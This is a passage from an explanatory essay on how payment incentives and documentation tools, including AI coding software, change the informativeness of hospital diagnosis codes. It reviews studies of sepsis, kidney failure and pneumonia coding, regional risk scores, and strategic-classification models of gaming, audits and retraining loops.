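| Mutual information per stay (estimated) | 0.16 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Share of the reader's uncertainty removed (estimated) | 27% | 35% |

The first four rows are the published figures. The last two follow from them if doctors ordered blood cultures in about 21,300 stays each year, the average for the period.

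By 2013, most stays with the code did not meet the marker. A missing code, however, had become much more useful. About 7 percent of stays without the code met the marker in 2005, and fewer than 2 percent did in 2013. These changes roughly cancel, so the code was about as informative in 2013 as in 2005, even though a recorded code had become less reliable. A change in the number of blood cultures over the period would shift the estimates slightly, but the code would still be about equally informative in both years. Respiratory failure codes changed in the same way, though less. Their sensitivity rose from 40.0 to 54.6 percent, and their predictive value fell from 80.8 to 70.5 percent.

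The extra kidney failure codes may have been accurate. Rhee and colleagues deliberately chose a strict marker, one that would count as organ failure under almost any definition. Kidney specialists, meanwhile, had loosened their definition of acute kidney injury, and a version published in 2007 counted a creatinine rise of only 0.3 mg/dL as the first stage. The average rise in patients with the code fell from 1.99 mg/dL in 2005 to 1.49 in 2013, so the code had come to cover milder injuries. This is mostly a shift in what the code covers, and a reader who knows about it can allow for it on average, but still can't tell from the code which patients have severe injuries.

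Money may have influenced which diagnoses the hospitals coded more completely. The only codes that did not gain sensitivity were those for thrombocytopenia, a shortage of blood platelets, which Rhee and colleagues point out was not on Medicare's list of major complications. Thrombocytopenia codes rose by 51 percent over the nine years and the matching clinical marker rose by 50 percent, whereas kidney failure codes rose as their marker fell. This is consistent with an effect of payment, but one type of code is weak evidence for a general pattern.

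There seems to be no national series of this kind, nor any series that goes back to the 1980s, when payment by diagnosis began. The longest comparisons cover about ten years at two hospitals.

### Sepsis codes rose faster than sepsis

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) took a wider but shorter view in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, using electronic records from 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and a failing organ around the same time. Signs of a failing organ included starting a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure, and a sharp change in certain blood tests.

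By these criteria, sepsis grew by 0.6 percent a year, statistically indistinguishable from no growth. Stays with an explicit code for severe sepsis or septic shock grew by 10.3 percent a year. Better recording of real cases explains some of this growth, since the share of patients meeting the criteria who also had the code rose from 24.9 to 30.5 percent, but it doesn't explain all of it. Over five years, the number of coded stays that met the criteria would have risen by about a quarter, and the number of all coded stays by about 60 percent. This implies that the share of coded stays meeting the criteria fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter. That figure is an inference from the trends, because the researchers checked the codes against full charts only once. That check, of 510 stays, put the codes' predictive value at 75.2 percent and their sensitivity at 32.3 percent.

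Anyone following the codes would also have thought hospitals were getting much better at treating sepsis. Deaths in the hospital fell by 7.0 percent a year among patients with the codes, but by 3.3 percent among those who met the clinical criteria. Some of that smaller decline came from patients leaving for hospice care, and the combined rate of death or discharge to hospice did not change significantly. The 2017 paper attributes the difference between codes and criteria to better recognition of sepsis, including milder cases. Like the kidney codes, the sepsis codes seem to have moved to a lower threshold, and a reader with access to clinical data can correct for that change.

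Clinical data can drift too. A high level of lactate in the blood can be a sign of sepsis, and doctors were ordering lactate tests more often each year. When Rhee and colleagues added lactate to their criteria, sepsis appeared to increase by 3.5 percent a year. They had expected this and had decided in advance to leave lactate out of their main trend.

*Comparison of trends in sepsis incidence and coding using administrative claims* (2015) reports larger changes at two academic hospitals between 2003 and 2012. Explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock rose by 706 percent, while stays with a positive blood culture, meaning one that grew bacteria or fungi, fell by 17 percent. Among stays coded as septicemia, or blood infection, the share with a positive culture fell from 50 to 30 percent. The 706 percent rise started from almost nothing, because the explicit codes had existed only since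 2002. A negative culture also doesn't rule out sepsis. In the 2017 study, only 17.2 percent of patients who met the clinical criteria had a positive culture. At the two hospitals, every method of finding sepsis from codes became better at catching the clearest cases, in which patients had a positive culture along with lactic acidosis or drugs to support their blood pressure.

Coded diagnoses can also fall while illness rises. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that between 2009 and 2018 sepsis rose by 2.8 percent a year by clinical criteria but fell by 4.0 percent a year by explicit codes. A widening gap between codes and illness therefore does not by itself show that somebody was coding for money.

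### What earlier records left out

Companies that sell documentation software say that past records were under-coded, and the evidence supports that claim. Explicit codes missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the 2017 chart review. In 2013, after years of more intensive coding, most of the organ failure codes at the Boston hospitals still caught 60 percent or less of the patients who met the clinical marker. The Boston paper also cites a study in which doctors properly documented acute kidney injury in only 43 percent of patients whose creatinine had doubled. More recently, in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers reading charts from 2019 found sepsis in 4.1 percent of hospital patients, while the codes found it in 1.0 to 1.4 percent, depending on the method.

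The lightly coded record of 2005 already omitted too much to be a true account, and fuller coding by hospitals can make such a record more informative.

But heavier coding can correct omissions only while there are omissions left to correct. In 2013, only about 290 patients at the Boston hospitals met the creatinine marker without having the code. Judged by that marker, heavier coding could add at most that many true cases, while more than 16,000 other stays remained uncoded. The under-coding argument is therefore much stronger for sepsis, where most cases had no explicit code, than for kidney failure, where most already did. Whether a new coding tool improves the record depends partly on how many cases were missing before it was introduced.

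### When pneumonia becomes sepsis

A hospital can also change what its records appear to show by moving patients from one label to another. A patient with severe pneumonia may also have sepsis or respiratory failure. Most statistics count her as a pneumonia patient if the hospital lists pneumonia as the principal diagnosis, but not if it lists sepsis first and pneumonia second.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 such patients and moves 100 of them from pneumonia to sepsis. Of these 100, 20 die, which makes them sicker than the typical pneumonia patient but less sick than the typical sepsis patient. (All of these numbers are invented.)

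| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with pneumonia listed first | 900 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 52 (5.8%) | 32 (4.0%) |
| Stays with sepsis listed first | 100 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 92 (9.2%) | 92 (9.2%) |

When the sickest pneumonia patients are coded as sepsis instead, the death rate falls in both groups, although the same people live and die. The patients who move are sicker than the remaining pneumonia patients but less sick than the existing sepsis patients.

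Something like this happened across the United States between 2003 and 2009. Stays with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis fell by 27 percent and deaths attributed to pneumonia by 28 percent, according to the medical news site MDedge. In *Association of diagnostic coding with trends in hospitalizations and mortality*, Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2012) found that more stays listed sepsis or respiratory failure first and pneumonia second, and that mortality fell among those patients too. When they combined the three groups, the drop in stays was smaller and mortality had barely changed. The causes they suggested, according to Infection Control Today, were broader guidelines on the signs of sepsis, a national campaign to catch it early, and higher payment for sepsis and respiratory failure. The national totals can't show how much each contributed.

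Relabeling explains only part of the reported progress against pneumonia. *Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial* covers an earlier period, 1993 to 2005, and combines the same three groups. The adjusted odds of death fell by 50 percent among patients with pneumonia listed first and by 30 percent in the combined group, so the improvement was real but smaller than it looked. The two periods overlap by only three years, so both results could be right.

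Relabeling is also not inevitable. In Scotland, the share of hospital stays with pneumonia as a secondary diagnosis remained about 2.5 percent from 2000 to 2012, according to *Pneumonia hospitalisations in Scotland following the introduction of pneumococcal conjugate vaccination*. But the Scottish database holds only six diagnoses per stay, compared with 15 in the American one, so it may miss some of the shift.

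Readers who have the whole claim lose little information to this kind of relabeling, because pneumonia is still listed as a secondary diagnosis and they can regroup the patients. But it misleads people who look only at the principal diagnosis, especially if they are comparing hospitals. Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues, in *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia*, calculated hospitals' pneumonia death rates with and without the patients whose principal diagnosis was sepsis or respiratory failure. Their data covered 250,016 stays at 329 hospitals between 2007 and 2010, according to MDedge's *Coding practices could bias pneumonia mortality rates, hospital rankings*. For 28.3 percent of the hospitals, including these patients changed whether they stood out as unusually good or bad. Among the fifth of hospitals that used the sepsis and respiratory failure labels most, 40.9 percent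 looked worse after the change and 7.6 percent looked better. Among the fifth that used them least, 20 percent looked better and none looked worse. When these patients were left out, a hospital could therefore look safer just because it labeled more of its sickest pneumonia patients as septic.

### Patients who moved

Doctors in some parts of the country also diagnose more readily than doctors in others. If Miami's patients have more recorded illnesses than Minnesota's, they may be sicker, or their doctors may look harder. To separate these explanations, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, followed 51,914 people in traditional Medicare who moved between regions from 2001 to 2003. They sorted the regions into five groups by how much Medicare spent on people in the last six months of life, a measure of how intensively local doctors practice.

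People who started in the same group of regions mostly had similar diagnoses and risk scores before moving, wherever they were headed, but they diverged afterwards. Among those who started in the least intensive regions, the average number of serious chronic conditions on record rose by 61.7 percent for people who moved to a similar region and by 100.8 percent for people who moved to a more intensive one. Each step up the five groups added 5.9 percent to a person's risk score. By the end, people who had moved to the most intensive regions had scores 19 percent higher than those who had moved to the least intensive. Yet death rates a year after the move were the same whether people had moved to more or less intensive regions.

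The main comparison left out people who died within three years of moving, and Song and colleagues could not check whether the new diagnoses were correct. They thought at least some were real illnesses uncovered by more testing, since tests and scans increased along with the diagnoses. Because doctors in traditional Medicare gain little by listing every illness, this evidence suggests that writers can differ widely without a campaign to raise payments, and that readers can't tell from a single record, such as a risk score of 1.2, whether a cautious doctor or a thorough one produced it.

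The same diagnosis can therefore predict different outcomes in different places. Welch and colleagues studied about 5.2 million people in traditional Medicare in 2007. Their results, reprinted in PNHP's *Lowering mortality by adding more diagnoses (a game)* (2011), show that among patients with one serious chronic condition on record, 51 per 1,000 died in the regions that diagnosed least and 38 per 1,000 in those that diagnosed most. PNHP, a group that campaigns for single-payer health insurance, blames upcoding. Welch and colleagues instead argue, in a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist's *Are you really sicker?*, that with more testing, the typical diagnosed patient is less sick. The study of people who moved fits their explanation better, though it doesn't exclude the other. Either way, the diagnoses still helped predict death. Nationally, deaths rose from 16 per 1,000 among patients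 with none of the conditions to 45, 93 and 154 among those with one, two and three.

### Risk scores, death and spending

If risk scores mainly measured illness, regions with high scores should have more deaths among people of the same age, sex and race. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues tested this in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment* (2013), using 2007 Medicare claims from 306 regions. The average number of doctor visits in the last six months of life ranged from 10 to 59 across the regions. Regions with more visits had much higher risk scores, but their death rates were no different. The fifth of regions with the most visits had 50.0 deaths per 1,000 people, and the fifth with the fewest had 51.0. After a standard adjustment for recorded illnesses, the rates became 46.4 and 56.3. The adjustment made care in the regions with the most visits appear to save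 many lives, because patients there had more illnesses on record.

A follow-up by Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues (2014), *A population health approach to reducing observational intensity bias*, compared several ways of predicting the regional differences in death rates that remained after adjusting for age, sex and race. Medicare's risk score explained 2 percent of these differences. It explained 20 percent after the researchers subtracted the part of the score that a region's visit rate could predict. An index that did not depend on doctors' diagnoses of chronic illness explained 65 percent. It combined hospital admissions for hip fractures and strokes with surveys of obesity, smoking and how often people felt physically unwell.

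The jump from 2 to 20 percent suggests that much of the problem was a difference in scale, which had hidden information in the diagnoses. The gap between 20 and 65 percent suggests that correcting the scale was not enough. However, these figures concern regional averages, and a score that does poorly at showing which region is sicker can still reliably show which of two neighbors is.

Risk scores looked much better as predictors of spending, which Medicare designed them to predict. The uncorrected score explained about half of the remaining regional variation in spending, and the corrected score explained 7 percent. Both results make sense if frequent visits produce more diagnoses and larger bills. A score can therefore keep predicting spending well even if it becomes a worse measure of illness, so an insurer or agency that checks its scores only against bills may not notice the change.

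Each study covers a single year, so neither can show whether risk scores became worse at predicting death as coding intensified. That would take a series of similar tests from before and after the change, and none seems to exist.

Readers can correct some of the differences between regions. In *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017) also studied how people's measured health changed around the time they moved. They attributed half of the regional variation in measured health to local diagnostic practices and calculated a correction for each of the 306 regions. The largest cut was 13 percent, for Miami, and the largest increase was 10 percent, for St. Paul, Minnesota. In Texas, unadjusted scores made patients in McAllen look 25 percent sicker than those in El Paso, and the correction reduced the difference to 15 percent.

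A regional correction treats every doctor in Miami alike. It makes the region's average fairer but can't identify the doctors who diagnose most aggressively or the patients whose diagnoses are weakest. It would also cut the scores of a cautious Miami doctor when they needed no correction. More specific corrections soon run short of data. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private plans' contracts by coding intensity using people who switched from traditional Medicare, in a 20 percent national sample. Its 128,455 switchers were spread over 427 contracts, half of which had 49 switchers or fewer. With so few people, it is hard to tell a plan that codes heavily from one that happened to attract sicker members.

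Corrections also go out of date when writers change their habits. Medicare announced in 2018 that it would pay skilled nursing facilities according to their patients' characteristics, and the new payments began in October 2019. *Too Sick to be True?* compares the diagnoses on these facilities' claims with the trend on hospital claims. It leaves out the year between the announcement and the start of the new payments, and finds that the nursing facilities recorded 10.6 percent more diagnoses than expected from the hospital trend. Any correction that Medicare had estimated from the facilities' earlier habits would have been wrong by about that much, though the comparison doesn't establish how many of the extra diagnoses were true.

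## What does theory predict when writers adapt to a known reader?

Skilled nursing facilities had about a year to work out which diagnoses Medicare's new payment rule would reward. Strategic classification studies situations like this, in which people can change their data in response to a decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models them as a game with two moves. A reader publishes a rule that accepts some cases and rejects the rest. Each writer sees the rule and can then alter its data, at a cost that both sides know. The reader wants its decisions to match the original facts. The writer wants acceptance, so it alters its data whenever acceptance is worth more than the lowest cost of securing it.

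Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. The rule would stop working once parents heard about it and filled their homes with books that nobody reads.

### Raising the threshold

As a made-up example, suppose an insurer pays a hospital $3,600 more for any stay with a severity score of at least 60 out of 100, and the hospital can raise the recorded score at a cost of $200 in staff time per point. The hospital profits whenever it needs to add fewer than 18 points to reach 60, so every stay that truly scores above 42 gets the higher payment.

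An insurer that knows the hospital's costs can undo this by raising the threshold to 78. A stay that truly scores 59 would then need 19 more points, which cost $3,800 and aren't worth buying. A stay that truly scores 61 needs only 17, which are worth buying at $3,400. The higher payment again goes only to the stays that deserve it. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs have a simple structure, in which each state of the data has its own price, a reader can get close to the best possible accuracy even if it has to learn from a sample of cases.

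This accuracy makes some deserving stays expensive to qualify. A stay that truly scores 70 used to qualify as it was, but now the hospital must spend $1,600 to qualify it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs over all deserving cases the "social burden". If deserving stays are spread evenly between 60 and 100, 45 percent of them need extra points, and the burden is $810 per deserving stay. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary threshold also increases the burden. They recommend that institutions consider thresholds between the two extremes, which would mean tolerating some gaming.

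Even when one reader recovers its own accuracy, the record can become less informative for everyone else, and neither paper measures that loss. No hospital adds more points than it needs, so the record shows a score of 78 for every stay that truly scores between 60 and 78. The insurer still makes the right decision about each stay, but the patient's next doctor can no longer tell a 61 from a 77.

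The method also depends on equal costs. Suppose a second hospital has fewer coders and pays $400 a point, so it can afford only nine points. No single threshold is then right for both hospitals. At 78, the insurer refuses the second hospital's deserving stays between 60 and 69. If it lowers the threshold to 69 to include them, it also pays the first hospital for undeserving stays between 51 and 60.

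Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between two such groups widens as the threshold rises. It can widen even if raising a score is equally hard for both groups, when deserving members of one group start with lower scores. They found that pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so the exercise illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure the burden.

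### True value and gaming ability

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) focuses on differences in writers' gaming ability, which is how easily a writer can raise its reported value without changing the underlying facts. Each writer also has a true value, and a reader who sees only the report can't tell how much of it comes from true value and how much from gaming ability. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a linear version of the model that can be solved by hand.

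Let t be a writer's true value, g its gaming ability and x its report. The reader pays b for each unit reported, so b is the weight it gives the report. Adding an amount d to the report earns the writer bd. Suppose this costs d²/(2g), so that each further unit of exaggeration costs more than the last. The cost of the next small addition is d/g per unit, and the writer stops when that equals b, at d = bg. Its report is therefore

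x = t + bg

The reader wants the payment to match t. If it predicts t from x with a straight line, the best slope is the covariance of x and t divided by the variance of x. Let t have variance 1, let g have variance s, and let the two be independent. The covariance is then 1 and the variance of x is 1 + b²s, so the best slope is 1/(1 + b²s). The two sides are in equilibrium when the weight that the reader already uses is also the best one:

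b(1 + b²s) = 1

The share of the variation in t that the report explains is also 1/(1 + b²s), so in equilibrium it equals b. The equation depends on how much gaming ability differs between writers but not on its average level, because the reader can subtract average inflation from every report.

| Variance of gaming ability (s) | Weight, and share of true variation explained | Share of variation in reports due to gaming | Information per report |
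|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | exact |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 15% | 1.36 bits |
| 1 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.83 bits |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 bits |
| 9 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.37 bits |

The last column is the mutual information between the report and the true value, with the added assumption that t and g are normally distributed.

At s = 1, after the reader subtracts average inflation, a hospital with a true value of 1 and average gaming ability has the same report as one with a true value of 0.32 and a gaming ability one unit above average. If gaming becomes three times easier for everyone, each writer's g triples and s rises from 1 to 9. The share explained falls from 0.68 to 0.40, and most of the variation in reports now reflects differences in gaming ability. If all writers have the same ability, s is zero and the reader loses no information, however much the writers inflate their reports.

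Medicare makes this kind of subtraction when it cuts private plans' risk scores across the board. The cut would be enough if all plans coded equally heavily, but how heavily they code varies widely.

Higher payments have the same effect as easier gaming, since tripling the payments also triples every writer's exaggeration at a given weight. Frankel and Kartik's "Muddled Information" also shows that adding a new reader can leave existing readers less informed. If only the patient's next doctor read a diagnosis code, the hospital would gain nothing by inflating it. When insurers and ranking agencies also act on the code, the hospital has more reason to inflate it, and the doctor's information can get worse even though the doctor doesn't pay the hospital.

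The result also depends on t and g being independent. If writers with high true values also tend to be good at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5, the share explained at s = 1 rises from 0.68 to 0.85. With a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.47. Frankel and Kartik suggest test scores as an example of a positive correlation, because well-off students tend to have both better schooling and better coaching. They suggest fake product reviews as a possible example of a negative one. In medical records, the correlation could be positive or negative, because very sick patients may be treated at a teaching hospital with a large coding department or at a poor rural hospital with hardly any coders.

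### Whether AI widens or narrows the differences

AI can make gaming cheaper and still help the reader, or harm it, depending on what happens to s.

Suppose all hospitals start with the same gaming ability, and a new tool adds two units to the ability of each hospital that buys it. When a tenth of hospitals have the tool, s is 0.36 and the share explained falls from 1 to 0.81. When half have it, s is 1 and the share is 0.68. The share returns to 0.81 when nine-tenths have the tool, and to 1 when all do. The damage in this case comes from uneven adoption and is temporary. A reader that knew which hospitals had the tool could avoid most of it by subtracting a separate amount for each group.

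But a tool that everyone has can also do lasting damage. Suppose half of all hospitals have a gaming ability of 1 and the other half an ability of 3, so that s is 1. AI raises the weaker group to 5 and the stronger group to 9. The gap between them grows from two units to four, even though the weaker hospitals improved fivefold and the stronger ones only threefold. As a result, s rises to 4 and the share explained falls to 0.50. Evidence that AI helps weak coders proportionally more would therefore not show that the record is safe.

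AI could narrow or widen the differences between hospitals. A chart supports a limited number of arguable diagnoses, so a tool that finds all of them leaves the best coding departments with little advantage. But gaming depends on willingness as well as skill. Hospitals that converted to for-profit status in the 1990s moved pneumonia patients into the highest-paying group far faster than those that stayed nonprofit, under the same payment rules. If AI gives every hospital the same skill, they will still differ in willingness, and greater skill may magnify those differences.

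The linear model also assumes a better record than hospitals ever kept. Without gaming, its reports are exactly true, whereas real hospitals left most sepsis cases without an explicit code. A small extension allows for this. Let each writer omit an amount u, which is independent of t and g and has variance v, so that the report is t − u + bg. The equilibrium condition becomes

b(1 + v + b²s) = 1

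With v = 0.5 and s = 1, the share explained is 0.55. A tool that removes the omissions and leaves gaming unchanged raises it to 0.68. If the tool also triples everyone's gaming ability, the share falls to 0.40. The two effects cancel out when gaming ability rises by about 60 percent. Vendors could therefore be right that their software corrects under-documentation, even if the record gets worse overall.

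### When the scale has a top

Even writers with identical abilities can make a record less informative if its scale has a highest value. In Kartik (2008), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a sender knows a value between 0 and 1 and reports it to a receiver, who then acts on the report. The sender wants the receiver to believe the value is higher than it is, but faces a penalty for lying that grows faster than the lie does. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and corrects for it, so she is not systematically fooled. A sender who told the truth would do badly, because the receiver would discount the honest report as if it were inflated.

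The receiver can decode a report only if the sender had room to exaggerate. Senders with different low values choose different reports, which reveal their values. Senders with high values have too little room left on the scale, so many of them give the same top reports. Some of this overlap occurs however large the penalty for lying is, and it increases as the penalty shrinks. If the scale has no top, the receiver can still decode every report even when the penalty is very small.

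Billing levels for medical visits have a maximum. Suppose a clinic bills visits at levels 1 to 5, the true levels are equally common, and every doctor adds the same number of levels, up to the maximum. Visits with different true levels are then billed together at level 5. This example is simpler than Kartik's equilibrium, where the size of the lie can vary with the true value, but the crowding at the top is similar.

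| Levels added by every doctor | Share of visits billed at level 5 | Information per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| 1 | 40% | 1.92 bits |
| 2 | 60% | 1.37 bits |
| 3 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 0 bits |

After every doctor adds one level, a reader who knows this can still work out the true level of any visit recorded as 2, 3 or 4. Only level 5 is ambiguous, because it covers visits that were truly level 4 and visits that were truly level 5.

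A diagnosis code is either present or absent, so crowding is a more serious problem. In an appendix to their paper on manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik analyze a two-valued report that every writer can game at the same cost. The reader pays for a coded case in proportion to the code's positive predictive value, which is the chance that a coded case is real. A false code costs the writer a fraction c of the payment for a case that is certain to be real. If c is smaller than the share of patients who have the condition, every writer claims the code and the reader learns nothing from it.

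The same reasoning covers larger values of c. Writers keep adding false codes as long as the payment exceeds c, the cost of faking a code. Each false code lowers the code's predictive value and so the payment, and writers stop when the payment has fallen to c. The predictive value therefore settles at c. If the invented hospital, with 1,000 stays and 100 true cases, codes all the true cases, the results are as follows.

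| Cost of a false code, as a share of full payment | Stays with the code | Positive predictive value | Information per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 80% | 0.38 bits |
| 40% | 250 | 40% | 0.23 bits |
| 20% | 500 | 20% | 0.11 bits |
| 10% or less | 1,000 | 10% | 0 bits |

Gaming is equally easy for every writer in this example, yet making it easier still destroys information. The result that equal gaming does no harm therefore applies much more to open-ended measures than to single codes. A risk score falls in between, because it adds up many codes and few patients come near its maximum.

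Medicare does not automatically pay less for a complication when its code becomes less reliable, so hospitals don't face the falling payment that stops false codes in the example. But in practice, the difficulty of supporting a false code varies from patient to patient. A false code for respiratory failure is easy to support if the patient was short of breath and very hard to support if she came in with a broken wrist. This variation keeps some information in the code, because patients with false codes will tend to resemble those with true ones.

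### Unknown costs and hidden rules

No insurer knows exactly what gaming costs each hospital. Hardt and colleagues tested how much this matters, using data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated a spammer's costs from the revenue lost by changing a message; removing a link to malicious software, for example, defeats the message's purpose. They then allowed for errors in those costs and for more or less gaming than their model predicted. Their method still classified reviews more accurately than a standard one that ignored gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. A rough estimate of costs may therefore be enough, at least when the reader knows which changes are expensive.

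Full knowledge of costs may not be enough when the costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. Finding one is intractable unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. These are worst-case results, so an insurer might still do well with a rough rule on ordinary claims, but better software alone can't guarantee it a good answer.

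Insurers often keep parts of their rules secret, whereas the basic theory assumes that writers know the rule. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Milli and colleagues describe romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers also suggest that a reader facing writers who learn slowly could raise its threshold gradually. A company that sells medical coding software to many hospitals could learn an insurer's rules much faster than a single hospital could, since it may see how the insurer decided thousands of similar claims.

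Secrecy can also make the muddling worse. In the linear model, a writer that has worked out the rule can game more easily than one that is guessing, so a rule that only some writers have worked out adds to the differences in gaming ability. An insurer that published its rule might see more gaming but interpret the reports better.

### Checking the facts

The models so far have no audits, so the reader can respond to an unreliable report only by changing the rule or giving the report less weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let it check individual claims too. They define a writer's "rent" as what it gains from gaming, after the cost of gaming, compared with its best honest alternative. Let p be the probability that the reader detects a false entry, and Δ the difference to the writer between getting away with it and being caught. Gaming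 doesn't pay when

pΔ ≥ rent

Suppose a false complication brings a hospital $3,600 and costs $600 to document, leaving a rent of $3,000. If the insurer detects it, the hospital loses the $3,600 and pays a penalty of the same amount, so Δ is $7,200. The insurer must then detect at least 42 percent of false entries to deter them. If AI cuts the cost of documentation to $100, the necessary rate rises to 49 percent. Without the penalty, the hospital risks only the payment, and the same cut in documentation cost raises the necessary rate from 83 to 97 percent.

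AI may matter more through its effect on p, because an AI scribe may have drafted the notes that an auditor checks. If half of all false codes survive an audit because the notes support them, an insurer that needs to detect 49 percent of them must audit nearly every claim that carries the code. Audits therefore protect the record best when they use evidence that the writer did not produce, such as a laboratory result.

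A reader can also use audits to learn what gaming is worth to different writers (their rents). Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure how much worse this reader does over T rounds of auditing than one that knew the rents from the start. For a single type of entry, the shortfall grows in proportion to the square root of T if rents vary smoothly between writers, but in proportion to T to the power 2/3 if many writers have exactly the same rent. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million rounds would be 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Hospitals that buy the same coding software might end up with similar rents, so a reader would learn those rents more slowly, even though the hospitals' reports would be easier to decode.

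In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, total welfare is highest when the reader audits just enough to deter gaming, because auditors sometimes accuse honest writers. Writers respond only to the product of the detection probability p and the penalty Δ, so rare detection with severe penalties can deter them as well as frequent detection with mild ones. A reader that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare detection and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent detection and mild penalties. An insurer that profits from refusing claims has even less reason to avoid false accusations than the reader in the model.

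Deterring false codes may also push hospitals toward a different kind of gaming. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital whose care teams can respond to payment rules in five ways: by changing codes, choosing patients, delaying care, adjusting effort, and deciding who gets scarce resources. When stricter audits stopped the upcoding, the teams' preference for low-complexity patients more than doubled. The teams follow behavioral formulas that the researchers wrote, so the size of this shift is weak evidence about real hospitals. But a model with one report and one way to game it can't represent this possibility. A hospital that turned away complex patients could keep an accurate record of the patients it accepted, so an analyst who looked only at the codes would consider the audits a success.

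## What happens when the reader keeps adapting too?

When an insurer's payments drift away from patients' true conditions, the insurer will eventually refit its rule to recent claims. Hospitals then adapt to the new rule, and the insurer refits again, in a cycle called the retraining loop. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) points out that most research on strategic classification covers only one turn of this loop, in which an institution sets a rule and people respond once.

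### Refitting after every round

The linear model from the previous section can run as a loop. As before, b is the weight that the reader gives to reports, and s is the variance of writers' gaming ability, measured against a variance of 1 in their true values. Suppose the reader announces a weight, the writers adapt to it, and the reader then learns the true values behind their reports, perhaps by auditing a sample. It works out which weight would have predicted those values best and uses that weight in the next round:

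new b = 1/(1 + b²s)

When the reader gives reports a high weight, writers gain by exaggerating, so the reports get worse and the reader gives the next ones a low weight. Exaggerating then gains the writers almost nothing, so the reports improve and the weight goes back up. The table follows a reader that starts by taking reports at face value.

| Round | Weight when s = 1 | Weight when s = 9 |
|---|---|---|
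| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| In the long run | 0.68 | 0.87 and 0.13 in turn |

When s is 1, each correction is smaller than the last, and the weight settles at its equilibrium value of 0.68. When s is 9, the equilibrium weight is 0.40, but the reader never reaches it. Instead, the reader relies on the record in one round and nearly ignores it in the next.

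The loop settles when s is below 4. Close to equilibrium, each refit multiplies a small error in the weight by −2b³s, where b is the equilibrium weight. The equilibrium condition, b(1 + b²s) = 1, makes b³s equal to 1 − b, so the multiplier is −2(1 − b). Because the multiplier is negative, each refit overshoots the equilibrium. The errors shrink only if b is above one half, which requires s to be below 4. Since b is also the share of true variation that the reports explain at equilibrium, the loop settles if that share is more than half. When s is above 4, the reader ends up alternating between two weights that add up to 1 and multiply to 1/s.

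The alternating reader relies most on the record when it is least informative. When its weight is 0.87, writers exaggerate so much that their reports explain only 13 percent of the true variation. When its weight is 0.13, the reports explain 87 percent. Even if the reader always corrects exactly for average inflation, its mean squared error is 3.0, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium. It would do better to ignore the reports and pay everyone the average, for an error of 1.0.

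Yet the record holds more information on average than it would in equilibrium, because writers barely exaggerate in alternate rounds. If true values and gaming ability are normally distributed, a report carries an average of 0.79 bits, compared with 0.37 in equilibrium. But the patient's next doctor can use this information only if they know which kind of round an entry came from. A researcher who pooled all the rounds and fitted a single line would explain 22 percent of the variation in true values, compared with 40 percent in equilibrium.

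If gaming gets easier, a stable loop can become unstable. If a new tool doubles every writer's gaming ability, s quadruples, which would move the reader in the table's middle column from s = 1 to the dividing line at s = 4. An insurer's retraining could therefore work well for years and then start to produce swings without any change in the insurer's software.

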